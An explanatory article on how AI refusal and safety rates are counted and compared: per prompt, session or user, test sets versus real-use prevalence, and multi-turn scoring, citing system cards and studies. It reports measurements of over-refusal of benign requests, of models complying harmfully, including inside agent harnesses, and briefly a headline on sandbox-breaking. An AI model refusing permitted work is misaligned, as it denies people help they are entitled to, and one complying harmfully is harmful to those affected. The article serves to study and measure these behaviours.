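# How AI safety and refusal rates are reported: prompts, sessions, users and time

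## What a safety or refusal rate counts

A safety or refusal rate is the percentage of cases in which an AI model, or the filters around it, behaved in a certain way. AI developers publish these rates in system cards (the testing reports released with new models), launch announcements and posts about how people use their products. Outside evaluators publish them too. Each rate is a fraction, and readers usually learn more about the numerator than the denominator.

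Here are three:

- 98.76% is the overall harmless response rate of Claude Opus 4.1 on single test requests that break the developer's rules, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*.
- "Less than 5% of sessions" is how often, on average, safeguards trigger on Claude Fable 5, as Anthropic put it when it launched that model in June 2026.
- "0.15% of users active in a given week" is the estimated share of ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

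The three figures have different numerators and denominators. The Opus figure is the share of test responses in which the model wrote a particular kind of answer. The Fable figure is the share of sessions in which a filter was triggered. The ChatGPT figure is the share of weekly users who typed a particular kind of message, regardless of how the model replied.

### The five parts of a rate

To interpret a rate, readers need to know which event was counted, which unit is in the denominator, which population those units came from, what time period the rate covers, and which judge or detector was used to determine whether the event happened.

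| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | reply does not help with the harm | safeguard hands a request to a less capable model | user shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| Unit | response | session | active user |
| Population | test requests that break Anthropic's rules | early use of Fable 5 | accounts active that week |
| Window | none, it is a test | "early data", no dates | one week |
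| Judge | grader of the test replies | the safeguard itself | OpenAI's detection system |

The event being counted can change from one figure to the next with little notice. OpenAI's figure for users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but its figure for messages, 0.05%, covers a broader category: explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Dividing one figure by the other therefore combines the difference between users and messages with the difference between the two definitions.

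Sometimes the unit is missing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. It doesn't specify whether this means fewer blocks per request, per session or in total, and a total can fall because people used the model less.

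The share of benign prompts that a single model refuses can vary by a factor of eighty depending on the prompt set. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on four public sets of test prompts. One of them, the Indian model Airavata, refused 0.62% of the benign prompts in BOLD, a set drawn from Wikipedia, and 1.56% of those in XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones. It refused 40.70% in OR-Bench, where harmless requests superficially resemble dangerous ones, and 50.04% in ToxiGen, a set about hate speech.

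The population of replies also depends on the product that produced them. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site in September 2026, the safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the product places ahead of the user's message) improved the results. A rate for the model without a system prompt covers a different population of replies.

Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same replies. On ToxiGen, one judge labeled Llama-3.1-8B's replies harmful for 0.11% of toxic prompts, and the other for 1.12%. For benign prompts, they labeled 8.61% and 8.71% of its replies as refusals. It's much easier to agree on whether a model declined than on whether a hedged, half-helpful answer did harm. Across all the models and test sets, the judges' refusal figures correlate at 0.990 and their harm figures at only 0.356.

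One author also read 50 XSTest cases where the judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. These counts total 88, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, unless the author scored agreement on a coarser scale than disagreement. The check therefore does little to settle which judge is right.

### Units, from a prompt to all traffic

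A prompt is one message that a person or a program sends to a model. The model's reply is a response, and the two together make a turn. Turns are easy to count in a chat but harder to count with an agent, which is a model that works through a task in steps and calls software tools. A person may type one instruction, and the surrounding software may then send the model file contents, search results and error messages for hours. If a job consists of one typed instruction and 199 automatic inputs, and the agent refuses once, the refusal rate is 100% when measured against typed instructions and 0.5% when measured against all inputs.

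A conversation is a series of turns that share one context, so the model can use earlier turns when it replies. A session is a period of use whose start and end the provider defines. It may be one conversation, several, or a long agent run, and providers often don't say which. Anthropic does not define the word in its Fable 5 announcement. The same announcement describes a genomics project that Fable's sister model, Mythos 5, carried out largely on its own over more than a week. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system.

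Suppose 1,000 agents each run for all eight days of a project, and a safeguard fires once. If the whole project counts as one session, safeguards fired in 100% of sessions. If each agent has its own session, the rate is 0.1%. If the provider also closes every session at midnight, there are about 8,000 sessions and the rate is roughly 0.01%.

An active user is an account that used the product at least once in the stated window. The number of accounts can differ from the number of people, because a family may share a login and one person may keep separate accounts for work and home. If 10 out of 1,000 people write something in a given week that a detector should flag, and each person has one active account, the rate is 1%. If everyone has two active accounts and the 10 write such messages on only one of theirs, the rate is 0.5%. If people share accounts in pairs, and no two of the 10 share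 with each other, the rate is 2%. This fourfold range matters for a figure as small as 0.15%.

An organisation is a business customer, which could be a single developer or a company whose app passes on requests from a million people whom the model's provider cannot tell apart. A flagged organisation might therefore have one employee or one customer who misused the model, or it might have been set up for misuse.

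Traffic means total use of a service, which can be measured in requests, sessions or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A week-long agent run can use more tokens than thousands of short chats but count as one session, so a claim about a percentage of traffic needs to specify the unit. Anthropic's promise to retain "all traffic" on its strongest models for 30 days needs no unit because it covers everything.

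### Refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance

Al Hasan and Biswas sort every response into one of three classes. In a refusal, the model declines, evades the prompt or states that it cannot do what the user asks. In safe compliance, it goes along with the prompt and the reply is benign or helpful, or corrects a harmful premise. In unsafe compliance, it produces, agrees with or assists something harmful. Every response lands in exactly one class, so for any set of prompts:

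refusal rate + safe compliance rate + unsafe compliance rate = 100%

Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% gives the rate of all compliant responses, both safe and unsafe. This equals the harm rate only when every compliant response is unsafe.

Safe compliance can be above zero even when every request is harmful. Lee, Sriram and Erichson show this in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, published in October 2026. They tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, which amount to "change this compound so that it does more damage". They ran each model alone and then inside five agent harnesses, the layers of instructions and software that connect a model to scientific tools. In the plainest condition they sent each request as written, three times, giving 150 responses per system. Three judges, all running on GPT-5.5, assessed whether each response was harmful, and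 the attack success rate is the share that met their criterion. A separate keyword-based detector marked explicit refusals.

The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives minimums because refusal and harmfulness are measured independently, so a reply could in principle be marked as both.

| System, direct requests | Explicit refusals | Harmful | Neither (at least) |
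| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 148 (98.7%) | 2 (1.3%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent | 28 (18.7%) | 75 (50.0%) | 47 (31.3%) |
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 69 (46.0%) | 4 (2.7%) | 77 (51.3%) |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent | 13 (8.7%) | 2 (1.3%) | 135 (90.0%) |

Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% happens to give the right harm rate for GPT-5.2 alone, 1.3%, because it refused 98.7% of the time. For GPT-6-Luna alone, the same subtraction would give a harm rate of 54%, twenty times the rate the judges found. Readers also can't infer from a fall in refusals whether harmful replies rose or fell. The DrugAgent harness cut refusals steeply for both models, but harmful replies rose from 2 to 75 with GPT-5.2 and fell from 4 to 2 with GPT-6-Luna.

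The paper doesn't list the keywords its detector uses, but any detector of this kind looks for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". It will tend to miss a reply that changes the subject, which Al Hasan and Biswas would class as a refusal, and it can count a reply that apologises and then helps anyway. The 46.0% is therefore the share of replies with recognisable rejection wording, not the share in which the model withheld help.

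Lee and colleagues say the other 77 replies may include incomplete and technically unsuccessful answers, but that the totals don't establish the mix. The three-way scheme has no separate class for replies that try to help but get the chemistry wrong. This gap matters because a model that gives such replies is safe only until it gets better at chemistry. The harm figure is also limited because language models judged the replies, and Lee and colleagues call for experts to check whether the harmful answers were correct.

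In the same study, one result reverses depending on whether one counts responses or requests. The mean attack success rate is the share of responses that were harmful. The study's main measure, pass@3, is the share of requests for which at least one of three responses was harmful. With GPT-5.6-Luna and requests rephrased in the past tense, the harness STELLA lowered the mean from 26.7% to 22.7% but raised pass@3 from 36% to 40%. The model alone gave 40 harmful responses across 18 requests, and with STELLA it gave 34 across 20.

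### Two refusal rates with opposite meanings

"Refusal rate" can mean the share of *harmful* requests that a model declines, which should be high, or the share of *benign* requests that it declines, which should be low. "Over-refusal rate" is a clearer name for the second. The two measures can appear close together. In the Claude 4.1 System Card, Anthropic notes under a table of harmless response rates that higher numbers are better, and the next section, on benign requests, has a column headed "Overall refusal rate".

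Both rates can rise at once. Anthropic found in June 2026 that, on cyber-related tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. "Sonnet 5 has a higher refusal rate" would be true, but it wouldn't show whether the model had improved. Some requests don't fit either denominator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a group of dual-use security tasks, which both defenders and attackers might want done, so the test's designer has to decide whether a refusal counts as a success or a failure.

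Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. On OR-Bench, Airavata refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.16% of toxic ones. They conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially uninformative about its vulnerability to hostile prompts. This conclusion is broader than the evidence, which covers only refusals of benign prompts. The comparison is also between different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious.

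### Test-set rates and prevalence

A test-set rate is a share of the prompts or conversations an evaluator picked, while prevalence is the share of units in real use that have some property. OpenAI reports both in the same post. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grading scored the updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with OpenAI's desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI selected its test examples because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

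So the remaining 9% is not the share of ChatGPT conversations that go wrong. It isn't even the share of conversations about suicide that go wrong. To estimate how often a bad reply to such a message occurs in real use, one needs a product:

share of all messages that get a bad reply of this kind = prevalence of such messages × failure rate on those messages as they ordinarily arrive

Multiplying OpenAI's prevalence figure of 0.05% by an invented failure rate of 1% gives 5 bad replies per million messages. Using the test's 9% failure rate would give 45 per million, but that rate shouldn't be used here because it comes from deliberately hard cases. The test does support a comparison between versions, which shows that failures on conversations of that difficulty fell from 23% to 9%.

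The two kinds of rate also change for different reasons. Prevalence can change while the model stays the same, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may shift as its users' behaviour and its own methods change. A test-set rate depends on what the evaluator puts in the set. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% for that model and 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a category that Anthropic had just added to the test.

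## How one set of records gives different rates for prompts, sessions and users

Suppose a small chat service logs one day of use. Five people open ten sessions and send forty prompts, and the model refuses four of the prompts.

| User | Prompts in each session | Total prompts | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 8, 6, 5, 3 | 22 | 2, both in the 8-prompt session |
| Ben | 5, 3 | 8 | 1, in the 5-prompt session |
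| Cleo | 3, 2 | 5 | 1, in the 3-prompt session |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Eve | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The refusal rate for the same day can correctly be reported as 10% of prompts, 30% of sessions or 60% of users. The model refused 4 of 40 prompts, and those refusals occurred in 3 of 10 sessions and affected 3 of 5 users.

Now keep the sessions as they are and move the four refusals around.

| Where the four refusals fall | Prompts refused | Sessions with a refusal | Users with a refusal |
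| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As logged | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| One each for Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| All Ada's, one in each of her sessions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| All Ada's, in a single session | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The prompt rate stays the same however the refusals are distributed among sessions and users. Even the prompt and session rates together don't determine the user rate. If 40% of sessions contain a refusal, the share of users who received one could be 80% or 20%.

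Four refusals for Ada are probably a different experience from one each for four people. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each rated 18 exchanges with an AI system that refused never, occasionally or often. Adding a reason to a refusal made participants more satisfied with it when refusals were infrequent, but not when they were frequent. Those refusals were about missing or conflicting information rather than safety, so the result may not fully carry over to safety refusals.

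### From prompts to sessions

Suppose the model refuses each prompt with probability p, and one refusal has no bearing on the next. The chance that it answers the first prompt is 1 − p, the chance that it answers the first two is (1 − p)², and the chance that it answers all n prompts in a session is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one refusal is whatever remains:

session rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each prompt has a 0.5% chance of being refused, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal is 4.9% in a session of 10 prompts, 39% in 100 prompts and 99% in 1,000. A low refusal rate per prompt can therefore affect nearly every long agent run.

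The formula can also be used to calculate the prompt rate from the session rate. If a share s of n-prompt sessions contain a refusal, the share of prompts refused is p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n). For example, if 5% of ten-prompt sessions contain a refusal, the formula gives a refusal rate of 0.51% of prompts.

Without the independence assumption, the session rate gives only a range. Take 100 sessions of ten prompts each, five of which contain at least one refusal. There must be at least 5 refusals, one per affected session, and there can be at most 50, if the model refused everything in those five sessions. Out of 1,000 prompts, that is between 0.5% and 5%. In general, when every session has n prompts:

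s/n ≤ prompt rate ≤ s

Assuming independence gives a prompt rate of 0.51%, close to the lowest that the session rate allows. When refusals are rare and independent, two seldom occur in the same session, so nearly every session with a refusal has exactly one.

Biologists have the same problem when they grind up several mosquitoes together and test the mixture for a virus. Tenywa, Hälg and colleagues (2025), in *DENV-2 Circulation and Host Preference Among Highly Anthropophilic, Outdoor-Biting Aedes aegypti*, tested mosquitoes from Dar es Salaam in pools of ten. In the Temeke district, 3 of 371 pools contained dengue virus. If each positive pool had one infected mosquito, the infection rate was 0.81 per 1,000, and if all ten were infected it was 8.1 per 1,000. The team's estimate, which assumes that infections are independent, also rounds to 0.81 per 1,000 because so few pools were positive.

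It is harder to defend assuming independence for prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are). A language model then labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.3% of the time overall. If each reply had independently had that chance of being a refusal, only about 1% of prompts would have received the same label all 20 times, but 73% did.

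Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the request, so someone who resends a refused request will probably be refused again. Larsen sampled each reply in a new conversation, so the study doesn't directly measure how refusals cluster within sessions. It also covered only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

The product's design can also cause clustering. When a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 flags a request in the chat app, Claude Opus answers instead. Anthropic's support pages warn that a user who switches back to Fable may set off the safeguard again if the original request is still in the conversation. If the user doesn't switch back, Opus stays selected for the rest of the conversation.

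That also makes it unclear whether to count only the prompts that trigger the safeguard or all the prompts Opus answers. If the safeguard fires on the third of ten prompts and the user stays with Opus, the safeguard fires once but Opus answers eight prompts. If every session had ten prompts, 5% of sessions went this way and the rest had no fallback, the safeguard would fire on 0.5% of prompts and Opus would answer 4%.

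### When sessions differ in length

Suppose 100 sessions again have 1,000 prompts between them, but 95 sessions have 5 prompts each and the other five have 105 each. The average is still ten prompts per session. If five sessions contain a refusal, there are at least 5 refusals, so the lower bound on the refusal rate is still 0.5% of prompts.

The upper bound now depends on which sessions were affected. Five short sessions contain 25 prompts, so if those were affected, the prompt rate can be at most 2.5%. The five long sessions contain 525 prompts, so if those were affected, it could be as high as 52.5%. With a session rate of 5% and a mean length of ten prompts, the model could therefore have refused over half of all prompts.

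Long sessions are also more likely to be affected. With an independent refusal rate of 0.5% per prompt, a 5-prompt session has a 2.5% chance of containing a refusal and a 105-prompt session has a 41% chance. If users move from short chats to long agent runs, the session rate will rise even though the model treats each prompt as before. *Meteorological and environmental drivers of West Nile virus prevalence*, another mosquito study, handles unequal pools by applying 1 − (1 − p)^m separately to each pool size m. If a provider published its session rate by session length, readers could do the same, provided independence were a reasonable assumption.

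Conversation length also affects the results of automatic classifiers. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers for emotional cues on individual messages and exchanges from a 28-day trial of ChatGPT use with 981 people. They marked a conversation as positive if a classifier flagged any part of it. They note that this can bias the results toward false positives in long conversations, since each extra message gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

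Without conversation lengths, it is hard to reconcile the toxicity rates reported for WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that detectors labeled 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of chatbot turns toxic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that 17% of the English conversations in WildChat's first release contain at least one toxic turn. The comparison is rough, because the turn figures aren't limited to English. But if toxicity were independent from turn to turn, about 20% of conversations with just two user turns would contain a toxic one. Either many of the conversations are very short or the toxic turns are concentrated in relatively few of them, and readers need the conversation lengths to tell which.

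There is an exact conversion that needs neither equal lengths nor independence:

prompt rate = session rate × refusals per affected session ÷ prompts per session

The last two quantities are means. In the log at the start, 30% of sessions were affected, those sessions averaged 4/3 refusals, and all sessions averaged four prompts, so the prompt rate is 30% × 4/3 ÷ 4 = 10%.

### From sessions to users

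The same reasoning applies when moving from sessions to users. If a safeguard triggers in 5% of sessions and sessions are independent, someone with 20 sessions has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of encountering it at least once. A rate of 5% of sessions can therefore mean that most regular users encounter the safeguard.

The same percentage of affected sessions can mean that many users are affected or hardly any. Suppose 100 users have 20 sessions each, and 100 of the 2,000 sessions (5%) are affected. The share of users affected could be anywhere from 5%, if five users account for all the affected sessions, to 100%, if every user has one.

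Users can also have different rates of their own. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the relevant formula for language models that make repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty. Translated to users, it is:

share of users with at least one event in k sessions = 1 − average of (1 − s_i)^k

Here s_i is user i's own session rate. The average session rate is 5% in every row below, and each user has 20 sessions.

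| Users' own session rates | Users with at least one affected session |
| --- | --- |
| 5% for everyone | 64% |
| 32% for a tenth of users, 2% for the rest | 40% |
| 50% for a tenth of users, 0% for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for a twentieth of users, 0% for the rest | 5% |

There is good reason to expect Claude Fable 5's fallbacks to be concentrated among certain users. At launch, Anthropic said that the model would hand most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus, so a biologist may be switched to Opus in most working sessions while a novelist never is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that fallback rates in outside evaluators' tests also varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on one of them, ProgramBench. Neither source shows how fallbacks are distributed across real users.

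People also tend to keep using a chatbot in the same way. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Individuals changed very little on measures such as message complexity, task type and task completion. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than the changes within individuals over time. The study didn't measure refusals, but if the kind of work someone does determines how often safeguards trigger, and that work stays the same, their next session will probably resemble the last.

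The exact conversion has the same form as the one for prompts:

user rate = session rate × sessions per user ÷ affected sessions per affected user

If 5% of sessions are affected and there are 20 sessions per user, there is one affected session per user on average. The share of users affected is 10% if those users average ten affected sessions each, and 64% if they average 1.56.

A provider that has published a session rate could let readers convert it to prompt and user rates by publishing four more averages: prompts per session, events per affected session, sessions per user, and affected sessions per affected user. The second and fourth are repeat rates, which describe how concentrated the events are. Without them, a reader can only calculate bounds on the prompt and user rates.

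Even these means don't show whether the affected users had similar experiences. If affected users average two affected sessions each, they could all have had two, or most could have had one and a few could have had fifty. To tell which, a reader needs the distribution, which gives the number of users who had no affected sessions, one, two to five, and so on. The reader also needs to know what period the distribution covers, since people have more sessions in a year than in a week.

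### Pooled rates and averages of each user's own rate

"The refusal rate per user" can mean the share of users who met at least one refusal, which is 60% in the log, or the average of users' individual refusal rates. Ada's rate is 9.1% (2/22), Ben's is 12.5%, Cleo's is 20%, and Dan's and Eve's are zero, so the average is 8.3%. Phang and colleagues' user-level statistic is of the second kind, since it measures the proportion of a person's conversations in which a classifier fired.

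Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, set this average beside the pooled rate, which is total events divided by total opportunities. Where user i sent n_i prompts and had x_i refused, and there are N users:

pooled rate = (x_1 + … + x_N) / (n_1 + … + n_N)

average of users' own rates = (x_1/n_1 + … + x_N/n_N) / N

Both are weighted averages of the same individual rates. The pooled rate weights each user by the number of prompts they sent. The average of users' own rates weights everyone equally, which is why Nie and colleagues call it a "fairness metric". Ada sent 22 of the 40 prompts, so she has 55% of the weight in the pooled rate and 20% in the average of users' own rates. If all four refusals are hers, the pooled rate is 10% and the average of users' own rates is 3.6%. If Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan have one refusal each, the pooled rate is still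 10% but the average of users' own rates is 14.1%, mostly because one of Dan's three prompts was refused.

Real logs can be much more lopsided. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of the English conversations in WildChat's first release involved a request for fiction. When they kept only one conversation per user, the figure fell to 7.1%. Of the users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The 34% figure is accurate for the collection, but it is a poor guide to what a typical user did.

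That gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. WildChat doesn't have accounts, so Gupta and colleagues had to infer users from IP addresses, locations and similar prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later release of WildChat with Copilot and found that the release heavily over-represents power users.

The pooled rate and the average of users' own rates can still differ after more data is collected. Nie and colleagues derive an intermediate weighting that gives the least noisy estimate, based on how similar one user's outcomes are to each other. But the derivation assumes that all users share the same underlying rate, so that both averages estimate the same number. If heavy users have a different rate from light users, the two averages generally measure different things. Statisticians who run medical trials on groups of patients call this "informative cluster size", which *Estimands in cluster-randomized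 trials* defines as an association between the size of a group and the outcomes in it. The behaviour of Copilot users suggests that chatbot logs will often have this property.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two products each have ten users, who all send only benign prompts. In each, one heavy user sends 910 prompts and nine light users send 10 each, for a total of 1,000. Product A's filter wrongly triggers on a question that newcomers often ask, while Product B's wrongly triggers on a kind of file that only the heavy user works with.

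| | Product A | Product B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy user's refusals | 1 of 910 | 40 of 910 |
| Each light user's refusals | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of all prompts refused | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Average of users' own refusal rates | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| Users with at least one refusal | 100% | 10% |

Product A looks four times better than B when refusals are counted per prompt, but about twenty times worse when users' individual rates are averaged, and ten times worse by the share of users affected. Both products have the same pattern of use, so the reversal comes entirely from which users are refused.

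A change in the pattern of use can also make the pooled rate and the average of users' rates move in opposite directions. Nie and colleagues give an invented example in which two users try an old and a new version of a website. The first user's success rate goes from 200 of 300 visits to 20 of 24, and the second's from 10 of 30 to 100 of 200. Both users do better, and the average of their rates rises from 50% to 67%. But the pooled rate falls from 64% to 54%, because most visits now come from the user with the lower rate. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Nie and colleagues, several of whom worked at eBay, say the two measures have moved in opposite directions in real experiments there, and that Yandex had reported the same.

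The pooled rate can improve even if no user's experience improves. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) points out that clicks per page view equal clicks per user divided by page views per user. Likewise, refusals per prompt equal refusals per user divided by prompts per user. If everyone in product A sent twice as many prompts, and the extra ones were all harmless requests that the filter allowed, the share of prompts refused would halve from 1.0% to 0.5%, although each person would still get exactly one refusal.

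## Rates measured on test prompts and test conversations

The refusals in a usage log depend on what people happened to ask. In a test, the evaluator chooses what to ask, so the score depends on those choices as well as on the model's behaviour.

### How Anthropic scores single prompts

In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5 with a harmless response rate and an over-refusal rate. Producing them takes four steps:

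1. Choose the requests. Anthropic has a set of harmful requests and a set of benign requests on sensitive subjects. Both sets cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages.
2. Collect responses. The model answers through the API (the interface that developers build on) with no system prompt. It also answers with a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.
3. Grade the responses. A response to a harmful request passes if it doesn't facilitate the harm, so both refusing and safely redirecting the user count as harmless. A response to a benign request is an over-refusal if the model declines to engage.
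4. Average the results. Each overall figure combines all the areas and languages. The API figures also combine responses with "thinking" (reasoning that the model writes before it answers) switched on and off.

Anthropic states that both rates are shares of prompts. But when a figure combines two thinking settings, a prompt can have two responses, so "share of prompts" could mean either the share of responses that pass or the share of prompts that pass in both settings. An average over settings would normally give the share of responses.

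These are the results for Opus 5 and the four models that Anthropic compared it with:

| Model | Harmless, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |
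| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

Sonnet 5 has the second-lowest harmless response rate on the API and the highest on claude.ai. Every model Anthropic tested in both places gave fewer harmful responses on claude.ai and refused more benign requests there. The system prompt is the likely cause, but it isn't the only difference for Opus 5, which always thinks on claude.ai.

The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rows give a rough idea of how repeatable the scores are. The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that a Fable model and its Mythos counterpart are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran the Opus 5 tests without its production safeguards. If it tested the older models the same way, the two rows are two measurements of the same model. Their rates of harmless responses differ by 0.15 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two other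 models means little.

### From 99.78% to 96.34%

Anthropic has published harmless response rates for a series of models, and a reader could easily line them up as a trend.

| Model | Harmless responses | Over-refusals | Card the figures come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | | Opus 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | | Opus 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% | Opus 4.5 |
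| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | | Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | | Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (API) | 97.46% | 0.35% | Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (API) | 96.34% | 0.09% | Opus 5 |

The test changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, so the nearly seventeenfold rise in the share of harmful responses, from 0.22% to 3.66%, can't be taken at face value. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review of that card, calls the harmful-request test "saturated" at 99.78%, meaning that it had almost no room to show further improvement. Anthropic added a separate group of harder, experimental tests in the Opus 4.6 card.

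Anthropic also changed the categories for Mythos Preview. It added the one for illegal and controlled substances, split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two child-safety categories into one, according to *Section 8*. In the Opus 5 card, the figures for older models no longer matched those in earlier cards, which Anthropic attributes to "routine evaluation updates".

Splitting a category can lower the average score even if the model's responses stay the same. For example, ten equally weighted categories, nine at 99.5% and one at 96%, average 99.15%. If the evaluator splits the weak category into two, at 99% and 93%, and weights all eleven equally, the average falls to 98.86%. If the evaluator pools all prompts instead of averaging categories, the split has no effect, because each category counts in proportion to its number of prompts.

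The safest comparisons are between rows from the same card, because Anthropic reports older models' results on the updated test. In the Opus 5 card, the rate of harmful responses on the API rose from 2.54% for Opus 4.8 to 3.66% for Opus 5. Anthropic traces most of the gap between Opus 5 and recent models to illegal substances and disordered eating, where Opus 5 sometimes gave more practical detail than harm reduction called for. If all 16 areas had equal weight and the whole increase from Opus 4.8 came from those two, Opus 5's harmful response rate in them would be about 9 points higher on average.

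So at least part of the decline is real, and it continued. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The published averages don't show how much of the seventeenfold rise comes from the models and how much from the test. Separating the two would require running Opus 4.5 on the current prompts.

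The over-refusal rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5 was an increase, since the review gives 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same test. The rate for Opus 5 was 0.09%, down from 0.35% for Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's test, Opus 5 helped with more of both the benign and the harmful requests than Opus 4.8 did.

### Scoring a conversation

A test with several turns needs a rule for turning many responses into one result. Suppose an evaluator runs four conversations of five turns each:

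| Conversation | Any harmful turn fails it | Only the last turn counts | A grader reads the whole transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: every response is fine | pass | pass | pass |
| B: harmful response at turn 2, refusals afterwards | fail | pass | fail |
| C: harmful response at turn 5 | fail | fail | fail |
| D: five responses that are harmless separately but dangerous together | pass | pass | fail |
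| Share that pass | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Only two of the 20 responses are harmful by themselves, so a rate per response would be 90%. A more lenient whole-transcript grader might also pass B because the model recovered, which would bring that column to 50%.

Each rule has a weakness. If one harmful turn fails the whole conversation, longer conversations fail more often, just as longer sessions are more likely to contain a refusal. If only the last turn counts, a model can give a dangerous answer, refuse the last request and still pass. Judging the transcript as a whole avoids both problems, but the result depends heavily on the grader's instructions and how well the grader handles long text.

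Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, judged against a rubric for the risk area. It warns against comparing scores between areas, because each area has its own rubric. Opus 5 scored 86% for child safety and 69% for suicide and self-harm (both on the API), but this doesn't show that it handles child safety better.

One of Anthropic's examples resembles conversation B. When a simulated user asked for research on how child grooming works, Opus 5 assumed good intent and gave more detail than Anthropic thinks it should have. It refused once later turns made the user's bad intent clearer. Scoring only the last turn would count that conversation as a pass.

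Multi-turn scores can be far below single-turn scores on the same subject. These are the API results for suicide and self-harm:

| Model | Harmless responses to single prompts | Conversations appropriate throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% |

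The model with the best single-turn score has the worst multi-turn score. The multi-turn figures have margins of error of 9 to 14 points, so the order in the last column is uncertain, but the drop from the first column to the second is much larger than those margins.

Conversation length is unlikely to explain the drop. If each turn independently had Opus 5's single-turn failure rate of 0.72%, a conversation would need about 51 turns to reach a 31% chance of at least one failure. For child safety, the same assumption implies no failures at any length, because Opus 5 passed 100% of the single-turn test, but it behaved inappropriately in 14% of conversations.

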